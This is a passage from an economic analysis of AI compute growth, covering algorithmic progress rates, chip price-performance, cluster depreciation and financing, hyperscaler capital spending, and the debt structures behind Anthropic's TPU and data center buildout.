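| Layer normalization (keeps values inside the network in a steady range) | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary embeddings (encode the order of words) | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| Both, plus FlashAttention (uses chip memory better) | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (shares stored values to save memory) | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
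| Sparse attention (skips some comparisons between tokens) | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

The compute-dependent methods did better in the larger model, as Sanderson and colleagues predicted, but they only matched the baseline. The gains from the supposedly compute-independent methods shrank, and the combined gain fell by about half when the model doubled in size. Two sizes so close together cannot show what happens in a run billions of times larger. The results are also inconsistent, because both compute-dependent methods ended with a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which by the paper's definition should have given them a gain of at least 1.

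The experiments show that researchers with little compute can still find useful improvements. However, the largest gains the paper collects from earlier work come from compute-dependent methods. It lists a gain of 20× to 50× for the transformer, compared with about 1.7× each for layer normalization and rotary embeddings.

### Whether gains from different years compound

Progress of 3× a year compounds to 27× over three years if each year's improvements still help in the third. Critics doubt this. Strict filtering of web pages helps a small model that needs only a little text, but a much larger model may need more text than the filter leaves. Patel and Han similarly write of their own results that small models benefit from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste, while large ones may do better with more text of lower average quality. Training data aimed at one year's benchmarks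 also loses its value when developers move on to harder tasks.

Gains from software that makes better use of a particular chip are also limited, because utilization cannot exceed 100% and engineers have to redo much of the work for each generation of hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates that changes to the core learning method, excluding the transformer itself, have added less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

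Defenders of compounding reply that the most important advances have lasted. Transformers, a better balance between model size and data, and reinforcement learning for reasoning all remained useful as models grew, and some became more useful. The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also includes a few direct comparisons of methods more than a year apart, which show gains of around 4× a year.

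Experiments that combine several improvements partly support the critics. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested a set of changes together and found a gain of 7.9×, although the separate gains multiplied to 21.7×. In Patel and Han's experiments, the separate gains of 12× from data and 3.7× from model design multiply to 44×, but the joint rate of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15× over six years.

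Suppose a factor of 1.6 from each year's 3× gain lasts, and the rest helps only that year's models. After three years, the total gain is 1.6³ × (3 ÷ 1.6), or 7.7×, instead of 27×. The objection therefore barely changes a one-year estimate but greatly lowers a forecast over several years.

### Progress since the first reasoning models

Most of the estimates above depend mainly on pre-training, and developers have since put much more effort into post-training. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved on some math and science benchmarks by about as much as they would have with 10× more training compute. This was a single jump, and the models also used more compute for each answer.

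Data that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 show how much of the recent improvement happened after pre-training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, compared models' prediction error after pre-training with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical prediction errors but scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower error than all three and scored 137. Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4.

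In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from OpenAI's data that the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training, except in GPT-4.5. Better data and reinforcement learning are more likely causes than scale-dependent gains, which cannot explain improvement in models whose training compute barely grew.

The pace may have risen again. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with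 research.

If scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and effective compute had been growing 15× a year, a 1.9-fold acceleration in scores implies growth of 15^1.9, or about 170× a year. With physical compute still growing 5×, algorithms would have to supply the remaining 34×. Even at the low end of METR's interval, they would have to supply 12×. Both figures are too sensitive to the assumed starting rate to use in a forecast, but they are well above 3×.

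The industry as a whole shows no such break. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 that month, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026, so the rate is still about 15 points a year. METR's evidence covers a single company and includes unreleased models, so the acceleration may not yet appear in public data.

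### The total with 5× physical growth

A reasonable range for algorithmic progress over several years is 2× to 6× a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range, based on research from 2024. The table combines this range with physical compute growth of 5× a year. The share of growth due to algorithms is measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time | Growth over three years | Share due to algorithms | Estimates close to this rate |
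|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 3.6 months | 1,000× | 30% | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2.1×) |
| 3× | 15× | 3.1 months | 3,400× | 41% | The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 4× | 20× | 2.8 months | 8,000× | 46% | Amodei's guess |
| 6× | 30× | 2.4 months | 27,000× | 53% | Ho and colleagues (2025); Lifland (6.3×) |

If physical compute keeps growing 5× a year, algorithms have to add only 2× for effective compute to grow tenfold. Scale alone would add 1.7×, so at the bottom of the range nearly all growth in effective compute could depend on buying more hardware. At 6×, algorithms contribute more than half of the growth, and much of that contribution would have to come from new methods or better data.

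Recent algorithmic progress may be faster than any rate in the table. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of current AI progress. If physical compute is growing 5× a year, a 60% share means algorithmic progress of about 11× a year, close to the 10× best guess in Epoch's newsletter. An 80% share would mean 625× a year, so that share is plausible only if physical compute has been growing much more slowly. If physical compute grew 2× a year, for example, an 80% share would mean 16× from algorithms.

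## What remains after discounting the cost of hardware

Companies have raised effective compute partly by spending more on chips every year, and that part of the growth will last only as long as budgets keep rising. Forecasts might therefore "discount for hardware investment", a phrase with no single agreed definition. It can mean removing the growth in spending from the growth in effective compute, which leaves the growth a developer could achieve on the same budget every year. It can also mean converting the purchase price of a cluster into a yearly cost, which a company can compare with its yearly revenue.

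### Computing power per dollar

On a fixed budget, a developer gets more physical compute only if chips improve faster than their prices rise. Epoch AI measures this using the chips that companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025:

**performance per dollar = combined computing power of all chips sold ÷ total spending on them**

Epoch estimates that bit-operations per dollar rose by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Bit-operations are operations multiplied by the number of bits in each, so a chip that doubles its speed by using 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers shows no improvement on this measure. Training compute in FLOP does double in that case, so FLOP per dollar grows faster than 49% a year for developers who switch to shorter numbers.

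The growth came in spurts, as buyers moved from one generation of chips to the next. The table shows each chip's share of spending in three quarters and its performance per dollar, with the H100 at its 2025 price set to 1.

| Chip | Performance per dollar | Early 2023 | Third quarter of 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.6 | 20% | – | – |
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 0.8–1.0 | 48% | 71% | 1% |
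| Nvidia H20 | 0.3 | – | 11% | – |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.7–1.8 | – | – | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.3 | – | – | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 and Google TPU v6e | 4.2–5.9 | – | 2% | 5% |
| All others | 1.1–2.4 | 31% | 17% | 15% |

Until mid-2024 most spending went to the H100, whose price fell only slightly, and average performance per dollar rose by 6% a year. Sales of the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, also held the average down. Then Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the GB200 and GB300, rose from zero to 79% of spending in five quarters, and performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Another period of rapid improvement may have begun since Epoch's data end. Nvidia sold nearly $20 billion of Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, in the quarter to October 2026, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026).

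With only three years of data, the average growth rate depends on the method used to calculate it. Epoch's 49% comes from a line fitted to all twelve quarters, while the first and last quarters alone give 40% a year. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as powerful. It is therefore 37 times as cost-effective, an average gain of 49% a year over nine years.

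Older estimates are lower. Rahman (2024) found that performance per dollar improves by around 30% each year. Epoch AI based such estimates on the launch prices of leading Nvidia chips, calculated as one-eighth of the price of an eight-chip server. The newer method reflects what companies bought, but it omits the cost of servers. It also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturers, so the chips appear cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

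Both methods use peak speed, which is a poor guide to memory and the links between chips. These matter a great deal for running AI agents. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its 8-bit compute grew only 2.6×.

### Growth on a fixed budget

At constant spending, effective compute would grow about 4.5× a year, the product of 1.49× from price-performance and 3× from algorithmic progress, compared with 15× with spending growth included. It would double every 5.6 months instead of every 3.1, and grow about 90-fold over three years instead of 3,400-fold.

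| Assumption | Price-performance | Algorithms | Growth at constant spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimates | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× |
| Older price-performance estimate | 1.3× | 3× | 3.9× |
| Low ends of both ranges | 1.36× | 2× | 2.7× |
| High ends of both ranges | 1.66× | 6× | 10× |
| Some algorithmic progress depends on scale | 1.49× | 2× | 3.0× |

Tenfold growth without higher spending is therefore possible only at the top of both ranges. The last row accounts for the algorithmic progress that comes only from larger training runs, since most of that progress would disappear on a fixed budget. As a forecast of growth if budgets stopped rising, the 4.5× figure is therefore more likely to be too high than too low, unless algorithms are now improving much faster than 3× a year.

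*The Price of Progress* reports that the price of running a model to reach a fixed benchmark score fell somewhat faster than 4.5× a year, but competition between sellers contributed to that fall.

A company that owns its chips would slow down more gradually than these rates imply. Suppose the computing power it buys grows 2.5× a year, and then its yearly spending stops rising. If it keeps all its old chips, its fleet still grows 1.9× in the next year and 1.7× in the year after, because each year's purchases are large compared with everything it bought before. Growth then approaches 1.49×. A company that rents all its compute on a fixed budget would slow down immediately.

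### Checking the figure against training costs

The cost of training runs offers a partial check. Training costs on Epoch AI's dashboard grow 3.5× a year, while training compute grows 5×, so a dollar buys about 1.43 times as much compute as it did a year earlier. Multiplying this by the 3× from algorithms gives 4.3× annual growth in effective compute at constant spending, close to the 4.5× above.

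However, the dashboard gives no period or interval for the 3.5×, and other estimates are lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest when they came out. It estimates that the cost of the final training run had grown 2.4× a year since 2016, with an interval of 2.0× to 2.9×. Using cloud rental prices instead gave growth of 2.5× a year, though the costs were about twice as high.

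If frontier training compute grew 4.2× a year, as Epoch found for 2018 to 2024, cost growth of 2.4× a year implies that compute per dollar grew 1.75× a year. That is faster than any of the price-performance estimates. Google's TPUs are a likely reason, since Cottier and colleagues had to estimate their production cost. Excluding TPUs, training costs grew 3.0× a year, which implies that compute per dollar grew 1.4× a year.

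Epoch AI has since extended the cost estimates to later models. The last column below divides compute by cost.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | $30 million | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ |
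| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $50 million | 7.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the cost of a training run grew 2.9× a year, while FLOP per dollar grew 1.44× a year. Gemini Ultra stands out because Google trained it on its own TPUs. Cost growth may have sped up recently, since growth of 2.4× a year from GPT-4 would have put the cost of a training run at about $300 million by the time Grok 4 came out.

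None of these checks is fully independent. Analysts calculate the costs from chip prices, so dividing compute by cost partly recovers the prices they started with. Their agreement still suggests that improvements in peak speed have carried over to real training runs.

### Spending as the factor off its trend

In the 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman said that for most of AI's history, researchers spent similar amounts on their experiments and got more compute mainly because chips improved. By 2023, he said, hardware budgets were the factor that was "really off-trend". At the rates he cited, effective compute grew about 11× a year, but it would have grown only 2.8× a year if budgets had stayed constant.

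Shulman estimated that the compute used for AI systems had risen by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude since 1952, with slightly more than half of the increase before 2010. That is about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2010 and 0.9 a year afterwards, roughly four times as fast.

Shulman used this history to estimate when human-level AI might arrive. The compute required is surely more than a fruit fly's brain uses in a minute and no more than it would take to repeat evolution by brute force. If it could lie almost anywhere in that range, one can spread the probability about evenly over the orders of magnitude. The chance that human-level AI arrives in a given year then depends on how many orders of magnitude developers cross that year. Shulman expected the current scale-up to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude within about ten years, and therefore gave that decade a large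 share of the probability.

The same argument implies a lower chance per year of human-level AI afterwards. Companies can redirect existing chip factories, money and researchers into AI only once, and after that these resources grow roughly as fast as the economy. If human-level AI has not arrived by then, Shulman expected progress to slow. Much of the redirection has already happened. Shulman put Nvidia's revenue at $25 billion a year, while Observer reports $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026.

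The fall in the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI depends on whether one counts physical or effective compute. At constant spending, physical compute would grow by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year instead of 0.70, so the chance would fall by about three-quarters. Effective compute would grow by 0.65 instead of 1.18, so the chance would fall by less than half. Effective compute seems the better measure, because a developer with better algorithms needs fewer operations to reach the same capability. Both estimates assume that the probability is spread evenly over orders of magnitude of compute. Someone who thinks human-level AI needs only slightly more compute than today's models use would expect it soon even on a fixed budget.

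### The yearly cost of a cluster

A training run usually costs far less than the hardware it uses. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the run cost only $40 million, including energy. The chips were still useful afterwards, so the $40 million includes only the value they lost during the run.

Economists use a similar idea, called user cost, to express the cost of owning equipment for a year:

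**yearly cost = value at the start of the year × (interest rate + physical depreciation rate + obsolescence rate)**

Interest is what the owner pays to borrow money for the hardware, or gives up by not investing that money elsewhere. Physical depreciation is the value lost to wear and failures. Obsolescence is the value lost because newer equipment does the same work more cheaply. Diewert's *Issues in the Measurement of Capital Services, Depreciation, Asset Price Changes* explains how to separate depreciation from changes in the price of the asset itself.

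For AI chips, obsolescence is by far the largest of the three. If price-performance grows 1.49× a year and a cluster costs $10 billion today, an equivalent one will cost 10 ÷ 1.49, or $6.7 billion, a year from now, so the older cluster will have lost $3.3 billion in value. Interest at 6% adds $0.6 billion, for a first-year cost of $3.9 billion. Cottier and colleagues left out hardware failures because their effect seemed small by comparison. The same calculation gives a cost of $0.8 billion for the fifth year, after which the cluster is worth about $1.4 billion.

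Companies more often spread the cost evenly, as with a mortgage. The yearly payment on a loan of P dollars over n years at interest rate r is

**payment = P × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)**

For $10 billion over five years at 6%, the annual cost before power is 10 × 0.06 ÷ (1 − 1.06⁻⁵), or about $2.4 billion. Epoch AI's cost model of a one-gigawatt data center uses almost the same ratio, with each dollar spent on servers and networking costing 24 cents a year. Each dollar spent on buildings costs 13 cents a year because they last longer.

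A rate of 6% is realistic for a borrower with reliable customers. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, borrowed up to $8.5 billion against its chips and customer contracts in March 2026, and the fixed-rate part carries interest of about 5.9%, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026). Riskier loans cost more. CoreWeave agreed to pay 4.5 percentage points above the benchmark rate for a loan to serve two customers without investment-grade credit ratings. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reports that a five-year loan in August, backed by customer contracts that last only about three years on average, cost 5.5 points above the benchmark. The interest on that loan would be 9.5% with a benchmark rate of 4%.

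| Repayment period | Yearly payment on $10 billion at 6% | At 9.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $3.7 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 5 years | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion |
| 6 years | $2.0 billion | $2.3 billion |

The repayment period matters much more than the interest rate. In Epoch's model, the whole data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, but this rises to $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. Electricity matters less, at about $0.6 billion a year under Epoch's assumed price and level of use.

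Yearly costs can keep rising for several years after purchases level off. Suppose a company's chip purchases have grown 2.2× a year and reach $10 billion, and it pays for each purchase over five years at 6% interest. It owes about $4.3 billion that year, because its earlier purchases were much smaller. If it then keeps buying $10 billion of chips a year, its annual payments rise to $11.9 billion within four years, nearly three times as much.

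### How long chips keep their value

Large companies usually assume that a server lasts six years, according to theCUBE Research, although some smaller cloud providers use shorter periods. The justification for six years is that a chip can move to less demanding work as it ages. It might train large models for two years, then serve the most demanding users, and finally handle simpler requests.

Critics think six years is too long. Fortune (2025) reports that Michael Burry, an investor who predicted the 2008 housing collapse, expected large technology companies to understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argued that the resale market could not support lives of five or six years. A buyer of used chips needs a data center with power and cooling, and most of the companies that have one are the ones that want to sell. The paper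 also predicted that once Blackwell chips were plentiful, running H100s where power was scarce would make no sense at any rental price.

That prediction has so far been wrong. H100 rental prices rose 35% and H200 prices 160% between January and October 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Prices for every model in the data were 9% to 143% higher than they would have been if chips lost value evenly over six years. In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said customers renewing multiyear rentals of H100-generation chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

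Demand for compute has outrun supply, which for now has more than offset the effect of obsolescence on rents. Owners benefit at renters' expense. A developer with a fixed budget could rent about a quarter fewer H100s in October 2026 than in January, so its growth at constant spending was well below 4.5×. If supply catches up, rents could fall quickly, and owners who counted on six years of income would bear the loss.

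### Why software reaches chips already installed

Better software can improve every chip a company already has, as Shulman pointed out, while a better chip design improves only the chips made afterwards. Suppose a company owns a million chips and buys another 500,000 during the year. If the new chips are twice as fast, its fleet does the work of two million old chips by the end of the year, a third more than if the design had not improved. If instead a new algorithm halves the compute needed for the same result, the fleet does the work of three million old chips running the old algorithm, and the chips it already owned improve as soon as the company adopts the new one.

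Some of these gains come from software written for a particular chip. Analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, whose note Fortune describes, said that such software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, a gain of about 1.15× to 1.25× per year. They gave this as a reason not to worry about depreciation, but the argument is weak if newer chips gain as much from better software. An A100 that doubles in speed does more work, but if its successors also double in speed, they keep the same price advantage for equal performance.

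Effective compute, though, includes the full gain from using better algorithms on old chips. A company that bought no chips for a year could triple its effective compute if algorithms improved by 3×, provided the new methods did not depend on larger runs. Buying chips on a constant budget would raise the gain to about 4.5×, or somewhat more at first if the company's fleet was still growing quickly.

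## The capital needed each year and who supplies it

On a fixed budget, effective compute would grow about 4.5× a year, so tenfold growth requires companies to spend more on hardware every year. If algorithmic progress stays at 3× a year, yearly spending has to rise from about $1 trillion in 2027 to about $11 trillion in 2030. The largest technology companies now spend more on hardware and buildings than their businesses bring in, so borrowing has become an important source of the money.

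### The spending that tenfold growth requires

With gains of 3× a year from algorithms and 1.49× from hardware price-performance, tenfold growth in effective compute requires spending to rise about 2.2× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $2.2 trillion in 2028, $5 trillion in 2029 and $11 trillion in 2030, adjusted for inflation.

The table below starts from Epoch AI's suggestion in May 2026 that capital expenditure (capex) on AI might be $1 trillion in 2027, which it described as almost 1% of world output. The last column therefore takes world output as $110 trillion. If world output grew 3% a year until 2030, the shares would be only slightly lower.

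| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in spending per year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2030 as a share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.4× | $3.4 trillion | $11 trillion | $38 trillion | 34% |
| 3× | 2.2× | $2.2 trillion | $5.0 trillion | $11 trillion | 10% |
| 4× | 1.7× | $1.7 trillion | $2.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion | 4% |
| 6× | 1.1× | $1.1 trillion | $1.3 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1% |

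Uncertainty about algorithmic progress affects the spending estimates more than anything else. If algorithms improve 2× a year, the spending required in 2030 is eight times what it would be if they improved 4× a year. The top row also gives the spending needed to keep effective compute growing 15× a year with algorithms improving 3× a year, since physical compute would again have to grow 5× a year.

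Required spending also depends on how fast price-performance improves. Epoch AI's May article assumed that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, with algorithms improving 3× a year, spending would have to grow 2.6× a year and would reach $17 trillion in 2030. The 1.49× figure applies only to chips, but companies also have to pay for buildings and power equipment. If those costs per unit of computing power fall more slowly than chip costs, required spending is higher than the table shows.

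The calculation assumes that the largest training run takes a fixed share of the hardware companies buy and does not get longer. A leading developer could instead take a growing share of the world's chips. If its share rose by a third each year, total spending would have to grow only 1.7× a year and would reach $4.7 trillion in 2030. The share could also fall, because serving customers uses the same chips and brings in the revenue. If it fell by a fifth each year, total spending would have to reach about $22 trillion in 2030.

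### Spending in 2026 and forecasts for 2027

The hyperscalers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta account for most of the capex that companies report. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put their combined spending at just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times gave $207 billion, up from $113 billion, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The totals differ because Fitzgerald includes Amazon's finance leases, long leases that work much like purchases.

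The table's capex figures come from Fitzgerald. Its free cash flow figures come from the companies' results, as collected in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026). Free cash flow is the money a business generates minus its capex.

| Company | Capex, third quarter | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
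| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $210 billion | over $630 billion | $720–740 billion | −$26 billion |

These totals overstate spending on AI. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or about two-thirds, of the company's capex. Alphabet said that 65% of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking, and 35% to data centers. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to Business Today's *Microsoft raises $25 billion as AI investments accelerate* (2026).

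IBTimes Australia's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), citing The New York Times, reports that the four companies' capex for 2026 is roughly three times what it was two years earlier, or growth of about 1.7× a year. Combined with 1.49× from better chips and 3× from algorithms, this would raise effective compute by nearly 8× a year. At that rate of spending, tenfold growth requires algorithms to improve by about 4× a year, or training runs to become longer or take a larger share of the chips.

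Amazon and Alphabet have told investors, without giving figures, that they will spend much more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion between them. Published forecasts cover different groups of companies. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Moody's* (2026) reports forecasts by the credit-rating agency Moody's and the bank JPMorgan. *KI-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investor site, gives figures from the rating agency Fitch. Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026) reports a forecast by S&P, also a rating agency, and Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports one by the market research firm TrendForce.

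| Forecaster | Spending covered | 2026 | 2027 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and CoreWeave | $800 billion | over $1 trillion | at least 1.25× |
| Fitch (analysts' consensus) | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | $772 billion | over $1 trillion | at least 1.3× |
| S&P | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion | – |
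| JPMorgan | All AI-related capex | just over $700 billion | $1.4 trillion | almost 2× |
| TrendForce | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion | 1.6× |

SpaceX, which now owns xAI, accounts for much of the gap between Moody's and S&P's figures. It plans to spend $88 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua.

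Only JPMorgan's forecast comes close to the required 2.2×. TrendForce's 1.6× would mean effective compute grows about 7× in 2027 if algorithms contribute 3×. Even that may be too high, because part of the extra money will go on higher prices. TrendForce raised its growth forecast from 50% to 60%, and EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) lists equipment costs as one reason budgets are rising. Meta gave a similar explanation when it raised its forecast earlier in the year.

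### How Anthropic financed its chips and buildings

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute, so somebody else has to pay for the hardware first. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project, of which $34.5 billion was for chips and $15.2 billion for data centers.

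The chips are Google TPUs that together draw more than one gigawatt of power. A company set up for this deal, AI XPV Platform, borrows the money, buys the racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It uses Anthropic's lease payments to pay interest and repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if the payments stop. Funds managed by the investment firm Apollo led the lending, alongside Blackstone and several global banks. To limit how much of the debt is not yet secured by equipment, the lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. About $24 billion is due to be released by summer 2027.

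Lenders chose between three tranches, or classes of debt, with different levels of risk.

| Tranche | Amount | Interest rate | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPU systems, supplies none of this money. If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks. The proceeds go to the lenders, and Broadcom then covers what A1 and A2 investors are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. Holders of the B tranche have to rely on Anthropic's payments and the value of the racks.

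The guarantee is worth at most the 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B, because A2 investors also have the advantage of being repaid first. On $24 billion, that limit is $660 million a year.

Anthropic's rapid growth made the lease much easier to afford. If the lease repays all $34.5 billion over five years at an average interest rate of 6%, it costs about $8.2 billion a year. At the end of 2025, that was about 90% of Anthropic's annualized revenue of around $9 billion, so lenders who committed money early in 2026 were relying on growth that had not yet happened. By May 2026, annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, and the same payments would have taken about 17% of it.

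The data centers use similar contracts. At each of five sites, a project company borrows money to construct the buildings and rents them to Fluidstack, a cloud company, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google protects lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

| Site | Developer | Power for computing equipment | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
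| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.3 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |
| All five | | 1,428 MW | $15.2 billion | $10.6 million |

At Lake Mariner, Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease with two five-year extension options. TeraWulf promised to fund completion of the buildings, and Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares in return for its support. Even so, the debt carries 7.75% interest, two percentage points more than the A2 tranche. Epoch suggests that investors wanted compensation for possible construction delays and for the limits on Google's guarantee.

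Epoch concluded that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its best evidence is the B tranche, whose investors lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom. But that was only 13% of the chip debt, so lenders still depended heavily on a larger company's credit.

Whether this method can supply much larger sums depends partly on the guarantors. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same platform for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment by 2028. At about $35 billion per gigawatt, that would require roughly $700 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion as before, its maximum exposure could approach $600 billion, though the exposure on each deal falls as the customer makes its payments. A supplier's guarantee is also least reliable when lenders need it, because a collapse in demand that made Anthropic default would probably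 also reduce Broadcom's own sales and the resale value of TPUs.

### Cash flow, bonds and share prices

Hyperscalers used to pay for their data centers out of profits from advertising, software and cloud services, but those profits are no longer enough. A Reuters analysis of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle found that their operations generated a record $542.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 29% more than a year earlier, while their capex doubled to $556.9 billion. According to Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026), the companies went from a combined surplus of $143.5 billion to a deficit of $14 billion as a result.

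The companies first freed money for capex by giving less to shareholders. They cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion, and Alphabet and Meta bought back none. This source has now nearly run out, since dividends and the remaining buybacks totaled $50.6 billion, less than a tenth of capex over the same nine months.

Some of the third quarter's cash flow figures need adjusting. Alphabet's result includes a $5.2 billion European Union fine and the cost of building up a stock of TPUs to sell. Outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late to Microsoft, so it spent $45.2 billion in the quarter instead of the planned $50 billion or so, which increased its surplus.

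Hyperscalers have turned to the bond market for much of the rest. According to Fitch, the five companies issued about $277 billion of bonds in the United States between January and November 11, 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 and less than $50 billion a year from 2020 to 2024. Fitch expects them to issue about $280 billion in 2027, assuming they borrow a quarter of what they invest. Goldman Sachs expects bonds to cover 35% of their investment. JPMorgan forecasts that AI-related bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings worldwide will increase from $368 billion to $450 billion.

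In mid-2026, the five companies had about $770 billion of debt by Moody's measure, plus $2.8 trillion of commitments that the measure mostly leaves out, Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reports. Those commitments include $1 trillion of data center leases that have not yet begun. The commitments make a sudden fall in spending less likely, but they also make it harder for the companies to cut back if AI revenue disappoints.

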